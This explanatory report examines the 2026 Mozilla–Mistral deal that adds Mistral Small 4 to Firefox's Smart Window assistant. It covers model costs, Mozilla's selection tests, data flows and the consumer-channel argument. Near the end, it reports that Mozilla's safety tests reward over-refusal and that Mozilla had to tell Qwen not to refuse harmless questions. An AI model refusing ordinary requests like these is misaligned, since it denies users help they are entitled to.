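# Firefox as a consumer channel for Mistral and European sovereign AI

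## What Mozilla and Mistral announced in September 2026

On 16 September 2026 Mozilla, the American maker of the Firefox web browser, and Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models, announced a partnership. A Mistral model would answer questions in Smart Window, an optional AI assistant inside Firefox. Mistral sells mainly to businesses and governments, and it presented the deal as a way to get its technology to the general public. How significant Firefox is as such a consumer channel depends on facts that neither company gave in September, such as how many people use Smart Window and how often they use Mistral's model in it.

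### The two organisations

"Mozilla" refers to both the Mozilla Foundation, a Californian non-profit corporation exempt from federal income tax, and its wholly owned subsidiary, the Mozilla Corporation. The Corporation, established in August 2005, pays tax and develops Firefox. Mozilla describes the pair as a hybrid of non-profit and market strategies and says the Corporation serves the Foundation's public-benefit goals. Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, who spoke for Mozilla in the announcement, is the Corporation's chief executive.

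Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Mensch had worked at Google's DeepMind laboratory and the other two at Meta (Fortune, 2025). Mensch is now chief executive, Lample chief science officer and Lacroix chief technology officer. On its company page, Mistral AI describes its business as "mission-critical AI for enterprises and governments". It lists organisations including the banks HSBC and BNP Paribas, the chip-equipment maker ASML, the French Ministry of Defence and the French public employment service, France Travail. Mistral also has its own chatbot, Le Chat, and released a new version in February 2025, so it had reached ordinary users before the Firefox deal, although it does not describe its business around them.

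### Language models, open weights and browser assistants

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its output depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts by training the model on huge quantities of writing. Running the trained model to get an answer is called inference. Each answer takes computing power, so somebody has to pay for every question a user asks. *Under the hood*, an account by Mozilla's engineers of a page-summary feature in Firefox for the iPhone, notes that the feature is free and that Mozilla therefore bears the whole inference cost.

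A developer that releases open weights lets anyone download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. The training code and data may stay private, so many people reserve the term "open source" for more complete releases. Mozilla's engineers wrote that they preferred open-source models but "had to settle for open weights" with an earlier version of Mistral Small.

The model in the September announcement is Mistral Small 4. Mistral released it on 16 March 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026), it has 119 billion parameters and accepts both text and images. It uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only four of the model's 128 specialised blocks. The model therefore uses about 6 billion parameters for each token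 and costs much less to run than its full size suggests. Mistral's list price is $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens.

Mistral Small 4 is cheap to run but too large for a laptop. Mistral's minimum recommended hardware is data-centre equipment, such as two Nvidia HGX H200 systems. The right to download the model is therefore most useful to organisations with their own servers. Firefox users who choose it in Smart Window are using a copy that runs on someone else's servers.

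Smart Window is a browser assistant, which connects a language model to what a person is doing in the browser. It runs in its own type of window, separate from Firefox's ordinary and private windows. Mozilla's *Get started with Smart Window* lists uses such as summarising the page on screen, comparing products across open tabs, sorting tabs into groups, and finding a hotel the user looked at last week. Smart Window cannot click buttons, fill in forms or buy anything. It works only in Firefox for desktop and requires users to sign in with a Mozilla account. Each request goes to a Mozilla server, which forwards it to the provider of the chosen model.

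Mozilla first showed the idea in November 2025 under the name AI Window, according to SiliconANGLE's *Firefox updates Smart Window, a new in-browser AI assistant* (2026). In spring 2026, Mozilla gradually opened the public beta to users in the United States and Canada.

### The terms the companies made public

The companies published separate posts on the same day. Mozilla (2026) named Mistral Small 4 as the model and the United States, Canada and France as the countries covered. France was the first new market for Smart Window and the first with official support for French. Mozilla wrote that more of Europe would follow later in the year but did not name the countries. Mistral AI's *Mistral x Mozilla* gave no model version but listed the United Kingdom and Germany as the next countries, expected before the end of 2026.

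Those dates come from Mozilla's schedule for Smart Window. In *What's new in Smart Window*, Mozilla employee bkidane had given users on a company forum the same order: France in September, the United Kingdom and Germany later in the year, and other large European markets in 2027. Mistral will therefore expand geographically through Firefox at the pace of Mozilla's launches.

Mozilla's *155.0 Firefox Release* (2026) shows that Firefox 155 had already opened Smart Window to all users in the three countries on 1 September, before the announcement on the 16th. Mozilla had also prepared to add Mistral in that release. In Mozilla's public task tracker, struong's *Update "Model choices in Smart Window" sumo article for Fx155* asked for a Mistral update to the help page, in English and French, by 1 September, and a volunteer had finished the French text by 10 August. Yet OMG! Ubuntu (2026), reporting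 on Firefox 155, listed only models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Google. Either Mistral's model went live some days after the release or nobody outside Mozilla had noticed it.

Mozilla said it had evaluated Mistral Small 4 for use in Smart Window and that the model's command of several languages was an important part of why it was suitable. Neither company published the results. Mozilla's *Model choices in Smart Window* describes in general terms how engineers test candidate models on summarising pages, answering questions about them and comparing products, run separate checks on harmful content, and consider the cost of hosting and running each model.

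Two days after the announcement, Rudra (2026) reported in *Bonjour! Firefox Smart Window Users Now Get to Use a French AI* that Mistral's model had replaced OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B as one of the three menu options. Mistral had compared the two models in March and claimed that its own matched or beat OpenAI's on three benchmarks while giving much shorter answers. These are Mistral's own figures, and the two benchmarks it discussed by name, LiveCodeBench and AA LCR, measure programming and reasoning over long documents. The results don't establish how the models compare at helping someone browse, especially in French.

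Firefox also used Mistral before September 2026. Its iPhone summary feature has run on Mistral Small since September 2025. Mozilla chose the model over Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored higher on summary quality, because Mistral Small was fast, cost at most a third as much per input token, and had open weights. eWeek's *Firefox 155 Expands AI, but Enterprise Controls Still Have Mobile Gaps* reported that a year later the model still served iPhones that could not use Apple's own AI for summaries. Desktop users can also open Mistral's Le Chat in the Firefox sidebar, where Mozilla's *AI on your terms* lists it beside Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The September 2026 announcement added Mistral to the assistant that can see a user's tabs and history.

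Mozilla and Mistral have not disclosed the commercial terms. Mozilla may be buying inference from Mistral as any customer would, or Mistral may be giving a discount or paying for its place. The companies also did not say how long the agreement runs or whether it guarantees Mistral a position on the menu. Mozilla's standing rule is that it may remove models from Smart Window at any time. Both posts omit the number of users and, importantly for sovereignty, the location of the servers that run the model.

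### Mistral's four reasons

Mistral gave four reasons why the partnership was important:

1. Open technology needs open distribution. Mozilla has campaigned for an open web for more than two decades and Mistral has released open-weight models from the start, so in Mistral's view the two belong together, and the partnership can show what open models are able to do for people around the world.

2. AI should suit local countries and cultures instead of arriving as an export. Mistral says that it is fine-tuning its models, that is, training them further, on regional languages and dialects. It promises the benefit to Firefox users worldwide, though in September Smart Window worked only in English and French and in three countries. Mozilla likewise described multilingual tuning as a core feature of the model. It is not clear from either company whether Smart Window runs a specially tuned version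 or the same Mistral Small 4 that anyone can download.

3. People should control their dealings with AI. Here Mistral pointed to privacy: Mozilla does not save conversations on its servers by default, and model providers agree to zero data retention, an undertaking not to keep prompts or answers after processing them. Mozilla holds every model in Smart Window to the same data standards, so this is an argument for Smart Window in general and gives nobody a reason to pick Mistral within it.

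4. Sovereign AI belongs in everyone's hands. In the usual sense, sovereign AI is AI that a state, an organisation or a person can use and control without depending on a foreign supplier. Mistral wrote that it traditionally serves "the enterprise", and that partners such as Firefox let it "extend beyond businesses and reach their consumers worldwide".

The fourth reason is the closest either company came to describing a consumer channel, and the idea comes from Mistral itself, not from press interpretation. It uses the word "their", and Mensch similarly said that the partnership brings Mistral's science to "Mozilla's consumers around the world". In both statements, the users remain Mozilla's and Mistral reaches them through Mozilla.

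In the post, Mistral tied "sovereign" to user control, transparency and open innovation, but did not define the word or make any claim about Europe. But Mozilla, the American partner, twice called Mistral a European AI company.

### Mozilla's aim

Mozilla argued that competition in AI has shifted from which model is best to which models people can access, and through which products. It fears that a few companies with closed models will control the browser, the search engine, the AI model and the services that connect them, which would make it hard for a better model from anyone else to reach users. Its answer is a browser that works with several AI providers and lets people switch between them. Enzor-DeMeo said that nobody should be "chained to one company's self-serving pipeline", and that the browser should be a place where providers compete and open source "has a seat at the table".

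This is an argument for having several providers, and Mistral fits it well as a young company with no browser of its own. Much of the argument would apply equally to another independent developer of open models. It also doesn't exclude the large firms that Mozilla worries about. Google, which already owns a leading browser, a search engine and a family of AI models, supplied one of the other models in Smart Window. Mozilla described its role in the deal by saying that it can "integrate and recommend Mistral without removing user choice". "Recommend" is stronger than "offer", which suggests that Mistral got more than a place on a list of available models.

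### "Powered by Mistral models" or "a new AI model"

Mozilla and Mistral AI described the same product change differently. Mistral wrote that Smart Window "is now powered by Mistral models". A reader of that sentence alone would conclude that Mistral's technology runs the whole assistant. Later in the same paragraph, Mistral made the weaker claim that it "will help power" Smart Window. Mozilla called Mistral Small 4 "a new AI model for Smart Window users", who can still choose from "a multitude of other AI models".

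Mozilla's phrasing is closer to how the product works, although "multitude" overstates the choice. Mozilla's *Smart Window*, the product's web page, offers "three models or bring your own", which means two ready-made alternatives to Mistral plus any model a technically minded user connects. The two companies' descriptions are compatible, since anyone who picks Mistral does get an assistant that Mistral powers, but they suggest very different shares of the traffic for Mistral, from nearly all of it to perhaps a third or less. Neither company has published the actual figure. The post with the looser wording carries the byline "By Mistral and Mozilla", so Mistral isn't solely responsible for it.

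## The argument that Firefox gives Mistral a consumer channel

In September 2026, the news outlet RuntimeWire made the fullest case for Firefox as a consumer channel. It argued that the deal supplies the "direct consumer distribution" that Mensch's pitch for sovereign AI had largely lacked.

Both companies had made similar claims. Mistral AI had promised to reach its partners' consumers, and Mozilla had written that "Mistral can reach Firefox users without owning the browser". RuntimeWire went further, saying that Mistral's position had a weakness before the deal and that Firefox repaired it. The claim about the earlier weakness can be checked against what Mistral offered the public before September 2026.

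### How the press reported the deal

Of eight outlets that covered the partnership, only RuntimeWire argued that it filled a gap in Mistral's business. Rudra, writing for the Linux site It's FOSS, attributed the idea to Mistral, which he said "is pitching this as sovereign AI reaching consumers". The other six relayed the announcement, with no claim in their headlines or summaries about Mistral's access to the public. The sample is small, and four of the eight outlets are French.

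The six picked out different parts of the news:

- Boursorama's *Mistral va alimenter l'assistant IA du moteur de recherche Firefox* (2026), on a French finance site, reported that Mistral's models would power the new assistant. It also called Firefox a search engine.
- Sudhanshu K (2026), in *Mistral AI has partnered with Mozilla to bring Firefox Smart Window*, likewise wrote that the partners would "power" Smart Window, and stressed privacy and languages.
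- Developpez.com, a French site for programmers, led with privacy in *La startup française Mistral AI et Mozilla annoncent un nouveau partenariat*.
- Belfiore (2026), in *Firefox lance son assistant IA en français, une première en Europe*, told readers of the French technology site Clubic that Mistral's model was becoming the recommended option in the United States and Canada.
- Rakt (2026), in *L’IA française de Mistral est désormais intégrée à Mozilla Firefox*, published by Journal du Geek, stressed the launch of Smart Window in France.
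- 窓の杜's *「Firefox」がフランス企業のAIモデル「Mistral Small 4」を導入、「Smart Window」で利用可能に* (2026), on a Japanese software site, presented Mistral as a European alternative to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Two of the French reports said instead that Mistral had helped Mozilla. Belfiore's headline said that Firefox's assistant had arrived in French "thanks to Mistral", and Rakt wrote that the partnership allowed Mozilla to launch the assistant in France. The dates only partly support these accounts. Smart Window had opened to French users two weeks before the announcement, and the beta had originally run on other companies' models, so it did not need Mistral to work. But Mozilla had planned to add Mistral in the same release, and it may well have wanted a model with good French before promoting the product in France.

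Rudra told readers to care about Smart Window if they wanted a research assistant without the trouble of setting one up. That reason applies to Smart Window with any model. He also tried Smart Window before it offered Mistral.

In September, the view that Firefox gives Mistral a consumer channel therefore came from the two companies and one commentator. Press coverage adds little support because most outlets were repeating what the companies had written, so the argument has to be judged on its premises.

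### The four premises

Neither company set the argument out step by step. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. **Mistral lacked a route to the public.** It sold to companies and governments, and few ordinary people met its models.
2. **Firefox reaches many people.** Mistral has no browser, and Mozilla has one with an established public.
3. **A place in Smart Window turns reach into use.** Some of the people who have Firefox will open Smart Window, and some of those will put their questions to Mistral's model.
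4. **That use strengthens Mistral and European sovereign AI.** Mistral gains income, recognition or bargaining power, and Europeans become less dependent on American suppliers.

Even if Firefox is popular, the argument can fail at a later step. A browser with a very large number of users would do little for Mistral if hardly any of them opened the assistant, or if those who did preferred another model. The fourth premise also combines two results that may not occur together, since a deal might pay Mistral well but leave European users just as dependent on foreign companies as before. These later steps depend on user numbers, the value of a recommendation, the location of the servers and the strength of Mistral's American competitors.

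Mistral could benefit from Firefox even if it already had many other ways to reach consumers, just as a food company with its own shops can benefit from selling in supermarkets. The first premise, that Mistral lacks good access to the public, supports the stronger claim that the deal is unusually important because it supplies something missing. If Mistral already had that access, Firefox would be one more outlet and RuntimeWire's reading would be much weaker.

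### Le Chat, Mistral's own consumer product

Mistral launched its public chatbot, Le Chat, on 26 February 2024, according to Mistral AI's *Changelog*. Users could talk to three models: Mistral Large, Mistral Next and Mistral Small. On 18 November 2024 Mistral added web search with citations, a canvas for drafting and editing, the ability to read documents and pictures, and image generation with a model from Black Forest Labs. These additions made Le Chat a general-purpose assistant like ChatGPT.

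Mistral aimed to serve the general public well before the Firefox partnership. In January 2025 it connected Le Chat to the newswire of Agence France-Presse (AFP), the French news agency, so that the assistant could use AFP's stories to answer questions. Mistral AI's *Purr-fectly informed* (2025), which announced the agreement, opened with the company's mission "to place AI in everyone's hands". Twenty months later Mistral gave almost the same phrase, with the word "sovereign" added, as its fourth reason for the Firefox deal.

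Mobile apps followed in February 2025, and people downloaded them more than a million times in the first two weeks. That month the French telecom operator Free began offering its mobile subscribers a year of Le Chat Pro, the paid version, at no extra charge. This bundle is the closest precedent outside Mozilla for the Firefox deal. Mistral was already finding consumers through another company's customer base, a method it described in September 2026 as extending beyond businesses.

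These figures don't show how many people kept using Le Chat. Someone can download an app and try it only once, and many subscribers may ignore a free year included with their phone plan. M.D. (2025), in a French profile of the company dated 7 February 2025, described Mistral as still unknown to the general public, although it was worth nearly €6 billion and was Europe's main hope against the American giants. This fits RuntimeWire's view, but it is one journalist's impression from the very start of the mobile launch, too early to reflect what the apps and the bundle achieved.

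Mistral then moved Le Chat towards the workplace. By 7 May 2025 a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, which codingbot3000 (2025), in *Mistral ships Le Chat*, had opened, was presenting the product as an "enterprise AI assistant" that a company could run on its own premises. On 28 May 2026 Mistral launched Vibe, an agent (a system that carries out tasks in several steps) with three modes:

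- Work, for productivity on the web and on phones, with scheduled tasks and connections to other software.
- Code, for programmers.
- Chat, which according to Mistral AI "preserves the legacy Le Chat experience for existing workflows".

Less than four months before it announced the Firefox partnership, Mistral called its main consumer product "legacy", a word software companies usually use for products they maintain for people who already depend on them while putting their effort elsewhere. Vibe still has a public chat mode, so Mistral has not withdrawn from the consumer market. But on the page announcing the Firefox deal, Mistral describes Vibe in its product menu as an "AI agent for long-horizon work". The two other recent posts listed on that page are about business data and modernising old software.

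### Why "direct consumer distribution" is the wrong description

Mistral already had a route to the public before the Firefox deal, so the premise that it lacked one is false if taken literally. By then, Le Chat had been open to anyone with a web browser for two and a half years, and its app had been available for suitable phones for a year and a half.

RuntimeWire's word "largely" leaves room for a weaker claim, that Mistral had ways to reach consumers but few people used them. This is plausible, given how Mistral describes its business and how it repositioned Le Chat. Establishing it would require figures for regular users, and downloads are a poor substitute.

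Even the weaker claim does not explain why Mistral's consumer presence was small. One explanation is distribution, since most people use whatever assistant their phone, browser or employer provides, and Mistral controls none of those channels. Another is demand, if people knew of Le Chat or could easily have found it but preferred a competitor. A third is that Mistral chose to focus on business customers. Firefox helps with distribution by putting a Mistral model in a browser people already use. It helps much less with demand, because a Smart Window user who prefers another model can switch to it. If Mistral chose to focus on businesses, the partnership may suit that strategy, because Mistral can leave the consumer product to Mozilla and keep its own staff on enterprise work.

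RuntimeWire's other adjective, "direct", describes Le Chat better than Firefox. Le Chat users have an account with Mistral and may pay it for a subscription, whereas Smart Window users sign in with a Mozilla account and choose from models that Mozilla selects. Mistral gained indirect distribution through Firefox, which may bring in people who would never have looked for Le Chat but gives Mistral less control over them.

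Open weights provide another route, which Mistral does not control. A participant in the Hacker News discussion recommended running Mistral Small 3.1 on a Mac and pointed to a 15-gigabyte version that worked well. This route is limited to people who are comfortable with a command line and own a capable computer, which excludes most of the public. It reaches even fewer people with Mistral Small 4, which is too large for such machines.

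### Mistral in Mozilla's earlier products

Firefox had offered access to Mistral in several forms before September 2026. Le Chat has been an option in the browser's chatbot sidebar since Mozilla began testing the sidebar in 2024. The sidebar opens the chatbot's own website beside the page the user is reading. Someone who picks Le Chat there uses Mistral's service on Mistral's terms, so in this respect the sidebar is a more direct channel than Smart Window. However, the sidebar lists Le Chat alongside much better-known products.

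Mozilla also offered a browser add-on that ran on Mistral 7B, an early and small Mistral model. According to umami_wasabi, a user of the discussion network Lemmy, by early 2025 Mozilla was hosting the model itself on Google's cloud and had promised not to share people's queries with Mistral. Forum posts are weak evidence for technical details, but this is an ordinary use of open weights. Mozilla could run the published weights on rented machines without involving Mistral, so a Mistral model can reach the public without giving Mistral any contact with the people who use it.

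The same user did not intend to try the add-on unless it supported a model running on the user's own computer. Another participant replied that a MacBook Pro could run it. One thread cannot show how common this objection to remote servers is, but the user was interested in open models, and such people might be expected to like a partnership between Mozilla and Mistral. Smart Window also sends Mistral requests to remote servers, so changing the model supplier would not resolve the objection.

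The most substantial precedent is Shake to Summarize, a Firefox feature for iPhone through which people were using a Mistral model a full year before the partnership. The user shakes the phone or taps a lightning-bolt icon to get a short summary of the web page on screen. *Time* magazine gave the feature an honourable mention in its list of the best inventions of 2025.

### How Mozilla chose Mistral Small for summaries

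Mozilla's published account of how its engineers picked the model is the most detailed evidence available of what Mistral offers a browser maker. The project began in early 2025 with five candidates: Mistral Nemo, Mistral Small, Jamba 1.5 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The engineers accessed all five through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for running models, and judged them on quality, speed, cost and openness.

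For quality, each model summarised the same set of web pages. Older automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE count how many words a summary shares with a reference text, and the engineers rejected them because they match human judgement poorly. They used another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as the judge. It scored every summary on four qualities:

- coherence: whether the summary reads clearly and logically as a text on its own
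- consistency: whether it is faithful to the page and free of invented content
- relevance: whether it concentrates on what matters most in the page
- fluency: whether the grammar and writing are good

The engineers then averaged the four scores. Gemini, Llama and Mistral Small scored highest, with Gemini consistently ahead. The three were about equal on texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, roughly the length of an average web page, but the gaps between them grew on longer texts, especially above 5,000 tokens. Mozilla limited the feature to pages shorter than 5,000 tokens, partly because quality fell on long pages. This excluded the pages on which the choice of model mattered most, which made it easier to accept a model that was not the best.

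The test has limits as a measure of quality. A simple average gives fluency the same weight as faithfulness, so a well-written summary with an invented fact can score as well as a clumsy but accurate one. The scores also came from a single AI judge, GPT-4o, although none of the companies with competing models made it, so there was no obvious source of bias towards any of them.

The engineers measured speed by how long a model took to begin its answer and how many tokens it produced per second. Mistral Small and Gemini 2.0 Flash were clearly the fastest on both measures.

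Mozilla compared the prices on Vertex AI in November 2025. The last column below shows what a million summaries would cost at those prices, assuming each page is 2,000 tokens and each summary is 200.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | A million summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | $0.10 | $0.30 | $260 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $0.35 | $1.15 | $930 |
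| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.30 | $2.50 | $1,100 |

On these assumptions, Mistral Small costs a little over a quarter as much as Llama and less than a quarter as much as Gemini. That is a strong reason to choose it for a free feature whose running costs Mozilla pays. The comparison with Google is not quite like for like, because the engineers had tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was no longer available by November, and listed the price of its successor instead. The prices also date from two months after the feature's release, so the table shows that Mistral was the cheapest option in late 2025, but not how much Mozilla expected to save when it made the decision.

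Mistral Small beat Gemini, a proprietary model, on price and openness. It beat Llama on price and speed, but not on openness, since both had open weights and liberal terms of use. Mozilla called the user's experience its top priority and said it would support open source where that did not lower quality. Openness was therefore secondary, and a cheap, fast open model from another developer could have won on the same criteria.

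The four criteria did not include European origin, independence from American suppliers or multilingual ability. So Mozilla first chose Mistral for a built-in Firefox feature because it was good value. It stressed languages and Mistral's European origin a year later, in the partnership announcement.

### What was new in September 2026

Mozilla wrote in its announcement that "for Firefox users, Mistral access starts with Smart Window Beta". This is historically wrong, because Firefox users already had Le Chat in the sidebar and iPhone summaries generated by Mistral Small. The sentence may still turn out to be right if "starts" refers to a wider programme that later brings Mistral's models to more parts of Firefox.

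Mistral's role in Firefox did change. People who shake their phones for a summary do not choose a model, and Mistral Small handles all of these requests on phones that do not use Apple's AI. Smart Window lists Mistral's model by name and Mozilla recommends it, but it competes with the other models on the menu. Mistral gave up guaranteed use in a narrow task for an uncertain share of a feature where people can ask about anything they are reading and see whose model is answering. That visibility may itself be valuable to a company that M.D. had described as unknown to the general public.

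Mozilla's earlier use of Mistral did not secure the company a place in Smart Window. Mozilla says its work on summaries helped guide its choice of models for later features, including Smart Window. But as Rudra pointed out, none of the three models available when Smart Window's beta began came from a European lab. Mistral was added later, with a newer model and for a harder task. The summary feature handles a single page of limited length, while Smart Window can also draw on tabs and history. Mistral Small's good result on short pages in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how well Mistral Small 4 performs in Smart Window.

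The public alliance was also new. The two chief executives presented the addition of one model as a step towards a more open market, and Mistral tied it to its message about sovereignty. Mozilla already used Mistral's models and could have continued to do so with just an engineering post to explain the choice. The publicity is useful to both companies whether or not many people use the model.

The first premise is true only in a narrower form than RuntimeWire stated. Mistral already had a consumer app, a telecom bundle and two places in Firefox, but it lacked a recommended place under its own name in the browser's built-in assistant.

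## How Smart Window works and what place Mistral has in it

Even when a user chooses Mistral in Smart Window, not every question goes to Mistral's model, and Mistral is not the only company that handles the questions. Suppose a woman in Lyon has been shopping for a folding bicycle. She opens Smart Window and types, in French, "Which of the folding bikes I looked at last week is the lightest?" Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* (the version current in late November 2026) explains most of what happens next, and Firefox's published code shows some of the rest.

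### Before the first question

Smart Window users need Firefox on a desktop computer, set to French, US English or Canadian English. They also need a Mozilla account, which gives Mozilla their contact details and a record of account activity. Mozilla's *Smart Window Terms of Use* (2026) requires them to be at least 18. During setup, they pick a model and decide what Smart Window may learn from. When It's FOSS tried the beta, the boxes for "Chats in Smart Window" and "Browsing activity across Firefox" were already ticked.

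If she leaves them ticked, Firefox sends data to Mozilla before she has asked anything. Her chats and recent browsing go to a Mozilla server, which infers her interests and returns them as Memories, for example that she is looking for a folding bike. Mozilla promises to delete the chats and browsing data after processing. The finished Memories are stored on her computer, as Mozilla advertises, but the browsing data used to create them goes to Mozilla first. Memories expire after a while unless later browsing suggests they are still relevant. Private windows are exempt.

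It is unclear how far back in a user's browsing history Memories can go. A reviewer for OMG! Ubuntu, testing a beta of Firefox 149, found Memories based on months of browsing before the feature was switched on. Mozilla called this a mistake and promised to use only activity after opt-in. Yet in September a Mozilla help page still said that Memories could draw on "anything stored in your browser history". Either the page was out of date or the fix was incomplete.

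### From the question to the model

When a user who has chosen Mistral presses Enter, a small model on her computer classifies the text as a chat or a search without sending anything off the device. For a search, Firefox may reword the query using her Memories, browsing or earlier chats, and then sends it to her usual search engine, whose own privacy terms apply. Mistral's model may then play no part, so counts of Smart Window users will somewhat overstate the use of Mistral.

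The bike question concerns her own browsing, so it should count as a chat. The assistant looks through the titles and addresses in her history, opens promising pages in the background and copies the relevant text into a prompt. It adds any Memories that seem useful and, for questions that involve a place, her estimated location. When she asks from the sidebar, it also includes the page on her screen. It has no access to passwords, payment details, unread e-mail or files on the computer, but the instructions that Mozilla wrote for its models in March 2026 permit it to use e-mail messages visible on the screen.

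Those instructions also show that one question can require several runs of the model, each of which somebody has to pay for. They give the model tools for searching the browsing history, listing open tabs, reading a page and searching the web. For the bike question, the model would first request a search of the history. Firefox would run that search and send back the results, and the model would then write its answer or request another tool. The March file covers the Alibaba and OpenAI models that Smart Window used at the time, but the tools belong to Firefox, so Mistral's model probably works the same way.

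Each prompt goes to Mozilla's proxy. According to the public description of the proxy software, Mozilla checks the user's login there, applies a per-user usage budget and forwards the request through LiteLLM, a program that gives models from many companies a common interface. Mozilla therefore handles both the user's identity and the text of the prompt, at least briefly.

The model provider receives only the text. It sees Mozilla's internet address instead of the user's and gets no identifier for her browser or computer, so, according to Mozilla's *Is Smart Window safe and private*, the AI service "cannot directly identify you". The text itself could still identify her, because the prompt may contain her name if she asks about an e-mail on her screen. Mozilla tries to filter sensitive details out of Memories, but it describes no similar filter for the text of pages.

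Mozilla promises that neither it nor the provider stores the conversation or trains models on it. Mozilla keeps chat logs only if a user agrees to share them, for instance when reporting a bad answer. The terms of use give Mozilla a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence over what users type, but only as far as needed to answer them. Mozilla also processes technical and usage data to keep the service running. Users cannot check the promises about storage, and the promise about the provider depends on a contract Mozilla has not published.

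### Web search and the answer

Suppose she then asks which shop has the lowest price today on the lightest bike. The model can't answer this from its training or from last week's pages, so Mozilla automatically sends a query, without personal identifiers, to Exa, a search company that became its partner in August 2026. Mozilla's *Firefox and Exa* (2026) describes a zero-data-retention commitment. The assistant reads the pages Exa returns and links to them in its answer.

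Exa may receive a lot of sensitive material. The March instructions required a web search for questions about prices, weather, medical symptoms and legal rights, because the model's knowledge might be out of date. If Mozilla kept that rule for Mistral, a question about a symptom normally passes through Mozilla, whoever runs the model, and Exa.

The answer comes with a list of the Memories used in the prompt, and she can remove them and run the question again. Firefox saves the chat on her computer and does not copy it to her other devices. Since Firefox 159 in October 2026, she can also have Smart Window watch a shop's page for a price cut (Schäfer, *Mozilla Firefox 159*).

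Users can also connect Smart Window to a model of their own. Mozilla's *Custom Models in Smart Window* gives two ways to do this, through a remote service such as OpenRouter or with a model running on the user's own computer. The prompt then goes straight to that model without passing through the Mozilla proxy. With a local model, the chat prompt can stay on the computer. If the model is remote, the service's operator sees the user's internet address and applies its own terms. Someone who connected Smart Window to Mistral's paid service would be a direct customer of Mistral, whereas picking Mistral from the menu does not make a user one.

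### The model menu before and after the deal

Smart Window asks new users to choose from three ready-made models, each labeled by style. Mozilla has changed two of the three since May 2026.

| Label | May 2026 | After the Mistral deal |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) |
| Flexible | Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) |
| Personalized | gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | Mistral Small 4 (Mistral) |

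The right-hand column combines several sources. Mozilla's task-tracker request *Update "Model choices in Smart Window" sumo article* records the Gemini upgrade, planned for Firefox 152. OMG! Ubuntu still listed Alibaba as a supplier when Firefox 155 came out, and Rudra reported that Mistral had replaced OpenAI in the Personalized option. In late November, Mozilla's product page *Built for getting stuff done* still offered three models but did not name them, so a later change is possible. OpenAI's model has open weights, so a determined user could still connect it as a custom model.

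Belfiore's description of Mistral as the recommended option in the United States and Canada is compatible with this, because Mozilla can recommend a model under any of the three labels. The evidence differs by country:

- **United States and Canada.** Mozilla named these two countries when it introduced Mistral Small 4. Belfiore's account fits this, although Mozilla did not explicitly connect its remark about recommending Mistral with the two countries.
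- **France.** In the same sentence, Mozilla promised French users access to the beta and support for their language, without mentioning the model. French users did get Mistral, since Mistral AI listed France among the places where it would help power Smart Window. Neither company said in its announcement whether Firefox recommends Mistral in France. It would be strange if it did not, given how much Mozilla made of the model's French.

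Mozilla has promised to "recommend" Mistral, but neither company has announced that Mistral has also become the default, the model people get without choosing one. Mozilla advertises "no defaults you didn't choose", and new users do have to pick a model. But the March 2026 configuration marks Alibaba's Qwen as the default for chat, probably as a fallback for when Firefox has no valid choice on record. In May, Mozilla also advised anyone without a preference to choose Flexible, which again meant Qwen. The promise to recommend Mistral suggests that this advice has changed in Mistral's favour.

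### How Mozilla labels and replaces models

The labels come from Mozilla's own comparisons. Mozilla called Gemini "Fast" because it gave shorter answers and produced text more quickly than the other two models. It called OpenAI's model "Personalized" because that model tailored its answers to the user more often, although all three could use Memories. If Mozilla applied the same test in September, Mistral Small 4 uses Memories more often than Gemini or Qwen. Mozilla may instead have replaced OpenAI's model for other reasons and kept the label.

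People who choose by label may not notice whose model they are getting. The selection screen in the early beta showed no model names, and the It's FOSS tester picked the Personalized option without realising that it ran on OpenAI's model. Under Mozilla's March instructions, the assistant was to introduce itself as Smart Window, built by Mozilla, and name the underlying model only if asked.

Mozilla writes separate instructions for each model, so an answer in Smart Window reflects Mozilla's work as well as the model developer's. Mozilla's safety tests measure how often a model refuses prompts designed to produce harmful answers, which favours models that refuse too much. Mozilla seems to have run into this problem with Qwen. Its instructions for Qwen warn against refusing harmless requests, such as questions about Harry Potter, while its instructions for OpenAI's model do not. Mistral Small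 4 may also behave differently in Firefox and in Mistral's own chatbot.

Mozilla has the right to remove any model and, under the terms of use, can also close Smart Window altogether. *Integrate modelChoice into smart/ai window model selection logic*, a change made for Firefox 149, makes the browser look up the model for each menu choice in settings that Mozilla delivers over the internet. Mozilla can therefore replace the model for a menu choice without waiting for a new version of Firefox. This could explain why reports on Firefox 155 still listed the old models.

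The same design may have brought Mistral some users who never chose it. Firefox stores the menu option a person picks, and Mozilla's settings determine the model behind that option. Anyone who had picked Personalized when it used an OpenAI model would have moved to Mistral in September, unless Mozilla asked them to choose again. Neither company has said what happened to these users.

A daily limit on chats also caps how much each person can use Mistral through Firefox. Mozilla considers the cost of running the models when setting the limit, which it calls "generous but reasonable" without giving a number. Users who reach it can keep browsing but can't chat until it resets at midnight US Eastern Time, usually 6 a.m. in France.

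### Why Mistral Small 4 is cheap to run

Smart Window is free to use, so a model's running cost matters a lot to Mozilla. Mistral Small 4 keeps that cost down through its mixture-of-experts design. An ordinary "dense" language model uses all its parameters for every token it reads or writes. In Mistral Small 4, a small component called a router scores 128 specialised blocks, or experts, for each token and picks the four that score highest.

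About 5% of the parameters are active for each token (6 billion of 119 billion). Mistral AI puts the active number at 8 billion, or about 7%, when it includes the layers that turn words into numbers and back. Its technical documentation gives a third figure, 6.5 billion (Mistral, 2026). All three counts give a share above 3%, the fraction of experts used for each token (four of 128), because some parts of the network process every token whichever experts the router picks.

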